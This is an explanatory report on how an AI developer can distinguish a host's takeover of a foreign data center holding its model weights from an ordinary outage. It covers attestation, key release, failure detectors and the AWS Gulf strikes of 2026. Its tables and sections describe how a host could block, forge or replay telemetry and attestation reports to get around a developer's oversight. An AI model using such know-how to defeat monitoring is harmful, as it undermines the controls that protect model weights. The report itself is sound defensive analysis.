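# Telling a takeover of a foreign AI facility from an ordinary outage

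## What counts as a takeover of a foreign AI facility?

When a foreign data center running an AI company's model stops sending data back, the company has to decide whether to cut off the cryptographic keys the machines need to run the model. The cause may be a severed cable or a failed power supply, or the local operator or the government behind it may have taken control of the building and everything in it. An outage and a takeover can look alike from another country for hours or days, so the company has to decide before it knows which has happened.

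The *developer* is the company that owns the model and monitors the facility from another country. The *host* is whoever controls the site, which may be the local operator, the state, or both. A *takeover* happens when the host openly or covertly gains physical or operational control beyond what the two sides agreed. An *ordinary outage* is a loss of service or contact in which nobody is trying to gain control, including one caused by third-party damage, even a missile strike on the building.

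Nobody has publicly reported the seizure of a frontier AI facility, so evidence about what one would look like has to come from related fields such as internet measurement, police seizures of ordinary servers and nuclear inspection. Some of this evidence applies better than the rest.

### What is at stake on the site, and who controls it

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. For practical purposes they are the model, because anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run it, retrain it to stop refusing requests, or pass it on without the developer's help. They are also easy to move. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a single disk and crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second link in less than 15 minutes.

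*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, explains why many developers keep copies of their models' weights abroad despite the risk of theft. In parts of the United States, a grid connection takes years, permits are slow, and some counties have stopped approving data centers. Other governments offer abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies. Inference, the work of answering users' queries, is also faster when the machines are near the users, whereas training can happen almost anywhere. Because a machine needs the weights to answer queries, a developer that trains only at home must still send its weights abroad to serve foreign users from nearby.

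Control of such a site comes in layers:

- The host holds the land, the building and the doors.
- The operator runs power and cooling, usually from a grid that the state owns or regulates.
- Local carriers run the cables, and the developer sees only what arrives at the far end.
- The machines may belong to the operator, a cloud company or the developer, but whoever is in the room can unplug one, open it or carry it away.
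- The developer keeps the keys, on a server in its own country.

Stargate UAE, the biggest current project, shows how many parties this can involve. It is a planned cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Under the announced plan, as described in Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi*, the Emirati AI company G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle operate it together, Nvidia supplies the AI systems, and Cisco supplies networking and security. The site's property developer is Khazna, a G42 company, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Instructions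 from the landlord and the state could therefore come from the same person.

### How a developer controls machines it cannot touch

Confidential computing is hardware protection meant to keep code and data unreadable to whoever runs the machine. The processor encrypts data before it leaves the chip package and isolates the protected program from the machine's other software, including the operating system that the host administers. Even a technician with full administrator rights sees only encrypted data. However, researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken several versions of this protection, and a host that has taken over a building has that access.

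Attestation is a signed hardware report of which chip, firmware and software are running. The chip signs the report with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer, and a remote verifier, typically the developer's own server, compares the contents with expected values. The report covers only the inside of the machine, so if soldiers walk into the hall and touch nothing, every machine keeps producing the same valid reports.

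Key release is the step that makes attestation useful. The developer ships the weights in encrypted form and sends the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation has passed. The machine then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts work. Some designs make the permission short-lived, so that the machine has to ask again every few hours or days; others let it keep the key until it restarts. The choice matters a great deal once contact breaks. With short-lived permission a cut-off facility stops by itself after a while. With the long-lived kind it can go on running the model out of the developer's sight. (Expiry works only while the software enforcing it stays intact. The key itself does not wear out.)

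Revocation means withdrawing a facility's right to keys. In its mild form, suspension, the developer refuses to release or renew keys and can change its mind later. It can do this without a working connection to the site, because it only has to refuse requests. In the severe form, the developer permanently destroys the keys, and restoring the facility requires shipping a fresh copy of the weights under new keys. Revocation stops future key releases, but it cannot recall keys that someone has already extracted or plaintext weights they have already copied, because the holder no longer needs anything from the developer.

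Besides attestation, the developer receives telemetry, which is status data from machines and building systems, such as temperatures, power draw, error logs and door alarms. A loss of contact is a period when expected telemetry does not arrive.

### Four kinds of takeover and the outages that resemble them

A state can seize a facility openly. Officials arrive with a court order or armed men, send the staff out, and take control of the doors, power and network. They may announce the seizure or call it a safety inspection. If they disconnect the network, the developer sees every channel stop at once. A grid failure, a cut cable serving the whole site or a national internet shutdown has the same effect. So does a fire that cuts the power, and as in a seizure, the staff stop answering their desk phones.

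A local operator may stop following the developer's instructions while leaving every machine on, perhaps because of a dispute over money or because its owner has told it to stop cooperating. Technicians might ignore a request to shut down a rack, the developer's visiting engineers might find that their badges don't work, or a promised camera feed might stay dark. A staff shortage or a botched update to the badge system can look much the same. The definition of takeover is also hardest to apply here, because it depends on what the parties agreed. An operator that cuts the power over an unpaid bill may be within its contract and gains no control over the model, but one that keeps the machines running and locks the developer out gains a good deal of control.

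Covert access under legal compulsion may involve no interruption. Governments can have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, as Brookings notes, and even close allies have their own legal and intelligence frameworks. If the order comes with a duty of secrecy, the operator's staff carry on as usual and tell the developer nothing. Any traces are likely to be small, such as a machine that restarts at an odd hour, a replaced component or a new firmware version, and routine maintenance leaves the same traces. Such access counts as a takeover if the developer had not agreed to it, even if a local judge approved it. Whether the developer agreed is harder to determine when its contract promises compliance with local law.

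In a coup or a war, the host can change. A rival faction or an occupying army holds the site, perhaps with the old staff still working under new orders. The similar ordinary outage comes from war damage, such as Iran's strikes in March 2026 on Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, which knocked out service without any attempt to run the machines. Evacuation can also leave a site unattended, much as it would be if soldiers had expelled the staff. Of the four cases, this seems the hardest to judge from a distance, because nearby fighting makes both a takeover and an outage more probable, and so is weaker evidence of capture than it first appears.

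### Two ways of being wrong

A false alarm is a revocation in response to an ordinary outage. Late detection is a revocation that comes only after a takeover has had time to do harm. With the same evidence, a developer can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other, because waiting to be surer gives a real captor more time.

Wrongly suspending service is easier to undo than missing a takeover. A developer can lift a mistaken suspension the next day, although its customers, which may include governments, will have lost service in the meantime. Abu Dhabi officials already use OpenAI's models, running in data centers inside the UAE, to help check food-import applications against the rules, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026). A developer that discovers a takeover only after someone has copied the weights has no comparable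 remedy.

The developer can weigh evidence about the cause by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under a takeover than under an ordinary outage. As an invented example, if total silence followed 90% of takeovers and 90% of outages, its ratio would be 1 and it would not help the developer identify the cause. If a particular change in the machines' firmware followed 30% of takeovers and 10% of outages, its ratio would be 3. Whatever the developer concludes, it later faces a second decision, called readmission, about whether to release keys again to a facility that was out of contact or suspended.

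### Gulf hosting at the end of 2026

The largest plans for American AI abroad are in the Persian Gulf. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the one-gigawatt first phase of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42 leads the project, which is backed by an agreement between the two governments. Saudi Arabia made its own deals during the same trip, centred on a national AI company called Humain.

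Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department did not authorise exports of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors to G42 and Humain until November 2025. That was enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country, but G42 had sought 100,000 processors a year. The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Humain received at least some chips in December 2025, while G42 had only a first batch by summer 2026.

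The US then moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category of longstanding NATO allies, under a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, described this as "enhanced favorable treatment". Sources disagree about how much oversight remains. Just Security reads the rule as letting Emirati state-backed companies buy chips in the millions and host frontier models without the security conditions on earlier shipments. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), stresses that only entities approved by the US government get access to AI chips. Both descriptions can be true, because the approved list includes G42. It also includes G42's affiliate Core42 and the local operations of American companies including Amazon and xAI, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes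 it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The companies most likely to host an American model therefore no longer need a licence.

Saudi Arabia got no such upgrade in July. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chip exports to overseas data centers that rent significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restored licence requirements for several country groups, including D:4. The UAE had left D:4 and one other group in July. The rule addresses part of a complaint about the July change, that it removed the limits on Chinese customers renting chips in the Gulf. But it concerns who uses the machines and does little about who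 controls the building.

Work on Stargate UAE continues, but the plan around it is shifting. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported on 26 October that the first 200 megawatts were still expected in 2026. The Reuters sources in The Straits Times said in September that the first phase would go ahead with added protection against air attack. They expected the rest of the five gigawatts to be spread across the country, some of it underground. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

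It is less clear whether OpenAI has committed to the site. On 15 September the Wall Street Journal, citing people close to the matter, reported that OpenAI had paused its plans to lease there and had signed no lease. *OpenAI suspende proyecto de servidores de IA* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, repeats that account and adds that officials had expected OpenAI to take 20% of the campus, or one gigawatt at full size. Four days earlier OpenAI had told Reuters that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE, which neither confirms nor rules out a lease. The agreements it signed in Abu Dhabi on 2 November cover government, investment and energy, and include a five-year deal to bring its models to Emirati organisations. The lease was therefore probably unsigned in mid-September, and its status since then is uncertain.

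The terms for the big campus may still be unsettled, and they determine what would count as a takeover rather than agreed control. But OpenAI's local inference service was already running on processors inside the UAE by November. Processors cannot run a model without its weights, so some of OpenAI's weights are almost certainly in the country already, whether or not there is a lease.

### The argument over siting AI abroad

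Supporters of Gulf hosting point to energy, money and speed. Just Security estimates that before the war, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, compared with two years in the United States. There is also a diplomatic case, since American officials may hope that shared infrastructure ties an influential partner closer to Washington. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran struck the data centers to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans, and that it failed.

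The war has weakened the economic part of this case more than Soliman accounts for. Just Security assumes a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. Under those assumptions, returns in the UAE are likely to fall below those in the United States. These are modelled figures, and cheaper insurance or a lasting peace would change them.

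Jurisdiction would remain a worry in peacetime. Brookings lists the host's legal powers over a facility and, separately, the leverage the host gains once a developer has spent billions on a site it can't easily leave. Just Security adds that the July rule left the US government with less visibility and less legal authority in the Gulf, which may make weights harder to protect from cyber theft. If that is right, a developer watching an Emirati site now depends more on its own evidence than it would have a year earlier. Concrete and air defences reduce the number of outages, but they don't help with any of these problems, and a host can seize a fortified site as easily as an unfortified one.

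Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's philanthropic arm, asks which workloads can go to which countries under what conditions, and does not conclude that foreign hosting is unacceptable. It expects the answer to vary with who operates the site and how closely the host's interests match those of the United States. Of these factors, a developer may have the most control over the choice of workload. A takeover can expose only the weights that are on the site, so a company can limit its loss by serving an older model abroad and keeping its newest one at home.

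## Why does lost contact not reveal its cause?

A developer learns about a foreign site mostly through messages from machines and sensors there, and those messages depend on power and cables that the host controls. When the messages stop, the developer knows that something between it and the machines has broken, but it usually can't tell what broke or whether somebody broke it on purpose.

### What the developer receives

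The simplest signal is the heartbeat, a short message that a machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Most servers also contain a small management processor that reports temperatures, power draw, errors and restarts, and that works even when the main processor is off. The rest comes from the building. What a developer gets depends on its contract, but a typical set would look like this:

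| Signal | Source | What the host controls |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | Software on the developer's machines | Power to the machine, and the network out of the building |
| Machine logs | The machine and its management processor | The same, plus physical access to the processor |
| Power and cooling readings | The building's control system | The sensors, the control system and the stored readings |
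| Door and badge records | The operator's entry system | The readers, the records and the list of who may enter |
| Chassis switches | A switch under the server's lid | Physical access to the switch, plus power and network |
| Cameras | The operator's cameras or the developer's own | Power, network and what stands in front of the lens |

The host can block a signal or forge it. The developer can have its machines sign their messages so that nobody can forge one without the machine's secret key, but signing doesn't help if the message never leaves the building. The host can both block and forge building readings, because it owns the sensors and the computer that collects their output. The developer can put its own thermometers and cameras around its racks, but they stop when the host's power or network does unless they have their own battery and radio link.

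Monitoring can also fail while the machines it tracks keep working. *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), from the status log of AWS, Amazon's cloud unit, describes a fault in Tokyo in November 2026. During part of a three-hour window, health data for machines in one group of data centers arrived late or not at all, and customers' alarms switched to "insufficient data". Machines already running were unaffected, and Amazon told customers to rely on their own telemetry instead.

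### Why silence is ambiguous in principle

In the 1980s, the computer scientists Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied a simplified version of this problem, in which computers must agree on a yes-or-no decision by exchanging messages that can take any amount of time to arrive. They proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no procedure can guarantee agreement if even one computer might stop without warning.

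The theorem is about agreement, but what matters more here is its premise that an observer can't tell a stopped machine from a very slow one if there is no limit on delay, no shared clock and no outside means of detecting a dead machine. Suppose that in one case a machine halts at noon, and in another somebody unplugs its network cable at noon while it keeps running. By one o'clock the developer has received the same messages in both cases. Any rule for inferring the cause from those messages, however sophisticated, must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong in at least one case.

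A firm limit on delay would help. If every message were certain to arrive within two seconds, a longer silence from a machine that sends constantly would prove that it had stopped. But a cut cable removes that certainty just when the developer needs it. Fischer and colleagues also assumed a network that eventually delivers everything and machines that never behave maliciously, and a foreign site offers neither assurance. (They were careful to add that their result does not make such problems unsolvable in practice, where engineers can make realistic assumptions about timing.)

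Even if the developer knew that a machine had stopped, it would not know whether a technician, a soldier or a blown transformer had stopped it.

### Timeouts and graded suspicion

Engineers use failure detectors, programs that guess from missing heartbeats which machines have stopped. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) works out what such programs can achieve if they are allowed mistakes. In the version it describes, each machine regularly sends an "alive" message, and the detector lists a machine as a suspect if no message arrives before a timeout. If a message arrives later, the detector takes the machine off the list and lengthens the timeout to avoid repeating the error. This is sensible for ordinary faults, but a host that causes a few harmless gaps can make the detector wait longer before suspecting a machine.

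Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, judged detectors by how fast they notice real failures and how well they avoid false alarms. For a given network and heartbeat rate, a shorter timeout makes detection faster but less accurate. No single timeout suits every user, because the harm from each kind of mistake depends on what the user does next.

An accrual failure detector outputs a number that rises as the silence lengthens, rather than a verdict of "running" or "suspect", and each user decides what to do at which level. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, give the example of a computer that hands out jobs to others. At a low level of suspicion it stops sending new jobs to the silent machine, at a higher one it gives the unfinished jobs to another machine, and only at a very high one does it remove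 the silent machine from its list. In a week-long test between Japan and Switzerland, with nearly 6 million heartbeats, their detector performed about as well as the established adaptive detectors.

The number, φ (phi), has a simple formula, which Akka's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, the documentation of a current software toolkit, gives as

φ = −log₁₀(1 − F(t))

where t is the time since the last heartbeat and F(t) is the share of normal gaps that are shorter than t. Akka estimates F by fitting a normal (bell) curve to recent gaps. A φ of 1 means that one normal gap in ten lasts this long, and a φ of 3 means one in a thousand.

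Take a machine whose heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. It sends 8,640 a day.

| Silence | Normal gaps at least this long | φ | False suspicions if this is the timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | 2.3% | 1.6 | About 200 a day |
| 16 seconds | 0.13% | 2.9 | About 12 a day |
| 18 seconds | 0.003% | 4.5 | One every 4 days |
| 20 seconds | 0.00003% | 6.5 | One every 13 months |

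Waiting six more seconds cuts the developer's false suspicions from 200 a day to less than one a year. Real networks produce more false suspicions than this, because long delays happen more often than a bell curve predicts. Still, the example shows why detecting lost contact is the easy part. In Cassandra, a widely used database, a threshold of 5 detects lost contact in 10 to 15 seconds, according to *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra*, a University of Illinois course slide.

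If the network deteriorates, as it might near fighting, and the standard deviation grows to 5 seconds, a 20-second silence gives a φ of only 1.6. The silence must last 35 seconds before φ reaches 6.5 again. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, the manual for another product, describes this as intended behaviour.

After two hours of silence on the original, steady network, φ would be about 2.8 million, which rules out a late heartbeat. But this doesn't help the developer work out who controls the building, because φ measures how improbable the silence is in normal operation, and the developer needs to compare a takeover with an outage. Two hours of silence are about as probable after soldiers disconnect the site as after a digger cuts its only cable, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

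Silence still has some value as a warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary outage silences the site on one day in 100 and a takeover does so on one day in 10,000. When the site goes silent, the chance that a takeover is under way rises from 0.01% to about 1%, because the developer can rule out normal operation. Continued silence changes that chance further only if takeovers and outages tend to last different lengths of time.

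If a detector wrongly reports that a machine has stopped, the system can make the report true by forcing the machine to shut down. Isis, an early system that Chandra and Toueg discuss, did this. A developer that issues short-lived keys can do much the same by refusing to renew them. The developer then has a fair idea of what the machines are doing, but still doesn't know who has physical control of them.

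### Amazon's Gulf data centers, March 2026

On Saturday 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against several countries, including the UAE. The next day Amazon's UAE customers lost contact with part of its cloud service, AWS. AWS's timestamped public log of this ordinary outage shows how slowly a cause can emerge even when the owner wants its customers to know what to do. The times below are Pacific, and the UAE was 12 hours ahead.

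**4:25 to 4:51 a.m.** Amazon later said the strike happened "around 4:30". The data company Snowflake, a tenant, said its own problems began at 4:25 (*Snowflake's *AWS* (2026)*). Amazon's first notice came at 4:51 and mentioned only "issues" in the UAE region. A tenant relying on its own monitoring could have known for almost half an hour that something was wrong without having any evidence of the cause.

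At 5:19 a.m., Amazon reported a "localized power issue" in one of the region's three availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power. A tenant with machines in the other two zones could check that they still responded, which made a national internet shutdown or the loss of the country's cables very unlikely. A local fault, an attack and a seizure of that one site all remained possible. If officials had cut the power during a seizure, Amazon would have posted the same notice.

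**6:09 to 8:59 a.m.** Power stayed off, and recovery was "multiple hours away". Data centers have generators for grid failures, so a long blackout suggests that something had disabled the generators too, or that somebody had ordered them off. The notices still gave no cause, but given the news, a careful tenant would probably have put an attack near the top of the list.

At 9:41 a.m., five hours after the strike, Amazon wrote that "objects" had hit the data center, "creating sparks and fire". The fire service had shut off the mains supply and the generators, and Amazon was waiting for permission to turn the power back on. A tenant could now infer a strike with some confidence. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* linked the fire to the strikes, although Amazon would not confirm the link and referred the reporters to its dashboard.

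The same notice shows how closely an emergency can resemble a takeover. Officials were on the site, they had cut the power, and the owner could not restart its machines without their consent. From the outside, only the fire distinguished this from a seizure, and a tenant had to rely on Amazon's account that there was a fire.

Amazon reported new errors in Bahrain at 9:56 p.m. and in the UAE at 9:59. A second UAE zone went down, and by 11:09 Amazon had blamed a "localized power issue" there and in Bahrain. Nearly simultaneous failures in two countries with separate governments and grids are hard to explain as a host seizing a building. They fit a coordinated attack or a fault in software that both regions share. The failures may, however, have been further apart than the three minutes between the notices. Amazon used the same phrase for all three sites, even though it had described the fire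 that morning, so customers learned what had failed but very little about why.

At 2:53 a.m. on 2 March, Amazon confirmed that the failures had also disrupted the console, the web page where customers manage their machines. At 6:22 a.m. it mentioned repairs to "facilities, cooling and power systems", which suggested physical damage. It did not confirm until 4:19 p.m., almost 36 hours after the first strike, that drones had directly hit two facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the attacks and cited Amazon's support for the US military.

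Asking other tenants would have helped only a little, because tenants that repeat the same provider add little independent evidence. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), a software company's incident page, mentioned "significant physical infrastructure damage" in both countries at 3:27 a.m. on 2 March, about 13 hours before Amazon confirmed the drones. Kong did not explain how it knew. Two hours later, Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) still referred to a power outage, as did Snowflake later that morning. *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), from the network company Alkira, gave the incident's start as 4:51, the same minute as Amazon's first notice.

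Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) provides evidence independent of Amazon's account. Cloudflare relays traffic for many websites and counts how often it fails to reach the servers behind them. For both Amazon regions, the failure rate rose on 1–2 March and stayed high for days. This confirms that an outage occurred and roughly when it began, but not why, because a failed connection looks the same whatever caused it.

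The five hours and the 36 hours measure how long it took for information to become public, not what Amazon knew internally. Its staff may have reported a drone by phone within minutes, and it may have had legal, safety or commercial reasons to publish less than it knew. An AI developer with its own people and sensors on site might be much better than a tenant at identifying the cause, and one that rents machines through a local operator could do worse.

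Amazon's estimate of the recovery time also grew, from hours on 1 March to at least a day on 2 March and several months on 30 April. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone to be hit, or only in Bahrain, where a second zone had failed in April. MongoDB, a database company, had already told customers on 1 April, on its incident page *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that data held only in Bahrain could not currently be recovered. A developer that can't reach the disks holding its model weights at such a site doesn't necessarily know that the disks are destroyed, and it may never be able to account for every copy.

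### What narrows down the cause

The order in which signals fail is more informative than the silence that follows. No one has measured it at a seized AI facility, but the way these buildings work suggests some patterns:

- If a cable is cut, all readings are normal until the same moment and then stop. Anything sent by another route continues.
- In a grid failure, the incoming supply drops first. Batteries drain over several minutes, and machines go dark in groups if the generators don't start.
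- A fire should show up as smoke or heat before the power goes.
- With a forced entry, doors and cameras change while temperature and power are still normal.

These patterns overlap. Firefighters open doors too, so a door alarm before a blackout is much stronger evidence of a takeover if no smoke alarm came before it. A host that cuts the network before entering produces the same pattern as a cable failure, whether or not it intends to.

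The order of events is useful only if the clocks are accurate. Amazon put the strike at around 4:30 in one notice and the resulting power cut at around 4:00 in another. Both times are evidently rounded, but taken literally they place the power cut half an hour before the strike. Developers therefore need each sensor's own timestamp, to the second, as well as the time its message arrived.

Networks continually announce to each other which internet addresses they can reach. Those announcements can disappear before, with or after the traffic, and the timing can give a clue to the cause. When Grenada's main provider failed in February, Cloudflare saw bursts of routing changes, then saw the provider's older-style (IPv4) addresses disappear just as traffic reached zero. It judged that the whole event may have been a routing problem. In Iran on 28 February, traffic fell below 1% of its previous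 level while the addresses stayed announced, which pointed to deliberate filtering.

The last readings before contact is lost also help. Some network equipment stores enough charge to send a final message, known as a "dying gasp", when its power fails, and a site's batteries can give servers minutes to report that the supply has gone. Such a message is useful even if the cause stays unknown, because if power really failed, the machines must request their keys again, which gives the developer another chance to refuse. If the last readings show normal power, the machines may still be running the model out of the developer's sight. This case is more urgent, although a failed cable could also explain it.

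Finally, the developer can pay for channels that don't share the site's weak points. The strikes disrupted Amazon's own monitoring service. Grafana Labs' *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026) shows that the monitoring company lost its entire UAE service and still listed the incident as open in late May. Collecting telemetry in another country avoids that problem, but the data still has to get out of the building. A small battery-powered box with its own sensors and a mobile or satellite link could send it.

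Suppose, again with invented figures, that such a link survives 98% of cable cuts but only 40% of takeovers, because the people in charge of the building find it and switch it off. Losing both connections is then 30 times as likely under a takeover as under a cable cut (60% against 2%). A fire or a missile could also destroy both, so the ratio for those causes might be close to 1. Losing both connections can therefore nearly rule out a cable cut, but the developer still has to use the order of events and the last readings to tell a raid from a disaster.

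The link's independence depends on who can turn it off. A mobile connection uses local towers. Cloudflare reports that Uganda's regulator ordered mobile operators to suspend public internet access before the election in January. A satellite terminal avoids the towers, but it still needs a clear view of the sky, usually from the host's roof, and in many countries a licence from the state that the developer is worried about.

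## What does changed attestation evidence show?

A host can block an attestation report but can't easily forge one, because the key that signs it is inside the chip. That makes attestation the best evidence a developer has about the machines themselves. But it is easy to misread, because checks fail for many ordinary reasons and can pass during a takeover.

### One check, from challenge to key

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the parties standard names. The machine, called the attester, produces evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the measurements that approved hardware and software should produce. A relying party then acts on the verdict. One of the document's examples is a manufacturer that uses attestation to protect a machine-learning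 model.

An AI server contains ordinary processors and GPUs, the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic, and the verifier needs evidence from both. A check runs roughly like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The machine must include the nonce in its report, so a recording of last week's report won't pass. NVIDIA's tools use a nonce of 32 bytes.
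2. The processor reports on itself and on the protected software. Its measurements are hashes, short fingerprints that change if anything in the measured software changes. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe how this works on TDX, Intel's form of confidential computing. A module in the processor measures the protected virtual machine as it starts, the processor adds an authentication code to the result, and a separate protected program checks that code and signs the final report.
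3. The GPU measures its own boot code, firmware and security settings and signs a second report.
4. The verifier checks the signatures by following a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer. A GPU's chain must have five, according to the Python edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. The verifier also asks the manufacturer's server whether it has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. NVIDIA generates these whenever it builds a new driver or new GPU firmware and publishes them on a central server, as NVIDIA's *Introduction* to that service explains. The developer supplies the expected values for its own software.
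6. If everything matches the developer's policy, the key server releases the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires this step to "fail closed", which means that an expired certificate or an unreachable key server results in no key.

The verifier's location matters. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for the AI company's encrypted hosting service, describes two arrangements. For AMD servers, the customer's own software sends the nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks it, using an NVIDIA server to help with the GPU. For Intel servers, the hosted machine first gets a signed token from Intel that is valid for a few minutes, and the customer then checks it.

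A developer watching a foreign site would do better to collect raw attestation evidence than tokens. It can store each raw report and compare it with last month's, whereas a token contains somebody else's summary of the evidence. Tokens also give the host another way to interfere, because the host can block the machines' connection to Intel and make the failure look like a fault at Intel.

### Reading a failed check

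The general edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that measurements may not match the reference values because of wrong settings, an altered device, altered software or harmful activity. It advises the user to reset the device, reload the driver and check again, and to stop using the machine if the problem remains. This is good advice for a customer who wants a working machine, but a developer that suspects the host should save the raw evidence before resetting the device, because a successful second check could also mean that somebody has put the original firmware back.

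| Result of the check | Harmless cause | Hostile cause | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | Time-out, driver fault, network failure | Host blocks or slows the reports | See whether the machine still serves queries and whether its neighbors fail too |
| Stale response (wrong nonce) | Software bug, or a late reply to an earlier challenge | Somebody replays an old, good report | Send several new challenges, which no recording can satisfy |
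| Expired certificate | Somebody forgot to renew it | Host holds back the renewed one | Check the dates, and test the same model at home |
| Revoked certificate | Manufacturer withdrew a flawed firmware version | The chip's signing key has leaked | Look up the manufacturer's reason |
| Verifier service down | Fault at the manufacturer | Host blocks the site's route to it | Contact the service from home and check the raw evidence there |
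| Firmware newer than expected | Operator patched before the developer updated its list | Somebody installed altered firmware | Look for the manufacturer's signed reference values for that version |
| Firmware older than expected | Missed update, or a spare part from storage | Somebody restored a version with a known flaw | Search stored reports for a newer version on the same chip |
| Debug mode on | Technician forgot to switch it off after a repair | Somebody wants to read protected memory | Refuse the key, then check again after a restart in production mode |
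| Unknown chip identity | Operator replaced a failed part | The report comes from a different machine | Compare with the delivery list and account for the old part |
| Unexpected reboot | Power failure, crash or patch | Somebody worked on the machine or started other software | Compare power readings, chassis switches and time offline |

How many machines fail, and where, is often more informative than the error itself. An expired manufacturer's certificate or a faulty reference file affects machines of the same type everywhere, including in the developer's own country, whereas the host can interfere only with machines in its own building. If an identical server at home fails in the same minute with the same error, the host almost certainly didn't cause the failure. Developers therefore have good reason to keep at least one server of each type at home, with the same firmware as the machines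 abroad.

A missing report is harder to interpret. All the protected virtual machines on an AMD server share the small security processor that produces their reports, and Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that the host can throttle access to it. A slow report may therefore mean that other virtual machines are using the processor heavily or that the host is restricting access. If the machine still serves queries at its normal speed, the developer can at least rule out a cut cable and a dead power supply.

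Certificate errors often come with an explanation. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verdict on an NVIDIA GPU shows whether a certificate is good, revoked or of unknown status, and includes the reason for a revocation. A leaked key is a much more serious reason than a withdrawn driver. "Unknown" means only that the status server couldn't confirm whether the certificate was good or revoked.

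Debug mode is the easiest failure to act on. Ordinary production work doesn't need it, so the developer can withhold the key without first deciding whether a technician was careless. An attack is also a realistic explanation, since one of the processor flaws AMD (2026) disclosed in February could let a privileged attacker switch on a debug interface in the chip.

The developer also has to weigh failures against the number of checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site has 2,000 machines, the developer checks each one every hour, and one check in 20,000 fails for a harmless reason. The developer will see two or three failures a day on average. It can refuse a key to each failing machine with little disruption, but suspending the whole site each time would make the site useless. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry standards body, warns that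 one bad signal can lead operators to wrongly condemn hardware worth millions. That warning concerns operators who scrap machines that fail, and withholding a key is far less drastic.

### Harmless failures that have happened

Google Cloud's *release notes* for its confidential machines record several failures that had nothing to do with an attacker:

- From June 2025, machines with AMD's or Intel's protection could no longer perform remote attestation if they ran either of two new Linux versions. Google told customers to go back to older ones.
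- In October 2025, a firmware update changed the format of AMD's reports from version 3 to version 4. Software that expected version 3 could break, even though the machines were fine.
- In July 2026, Google warned that some AMD machines might take longer to start from August, and expected a fix by November. A developer that treats a slow restart as a sign of tampering would have had to allow for this.

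Google also lists a fault in which GPU attestation may fail because the measurement at index 9 doesn't match. Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix, but for now customers must fully stop the virtual machine and start it again, since rebooting from inside it doesn't help. To a remote verifier, this would look like altered firmware followed by an unexplained restart, and tampering might look roughly the same.

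Sometimes a genuine machine can't be confirmed because the manufacturer hasn't published the values needed to check it. In the forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer of NVIDIA's H200 GPU pointed to a firmware version for which NVIDIA's server had no reference file. The customer's own policy can also cause a rejection. A user in *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100* had a GPU whose measurements all matched, but the final step rejected the result because one field didn't fit the policy.

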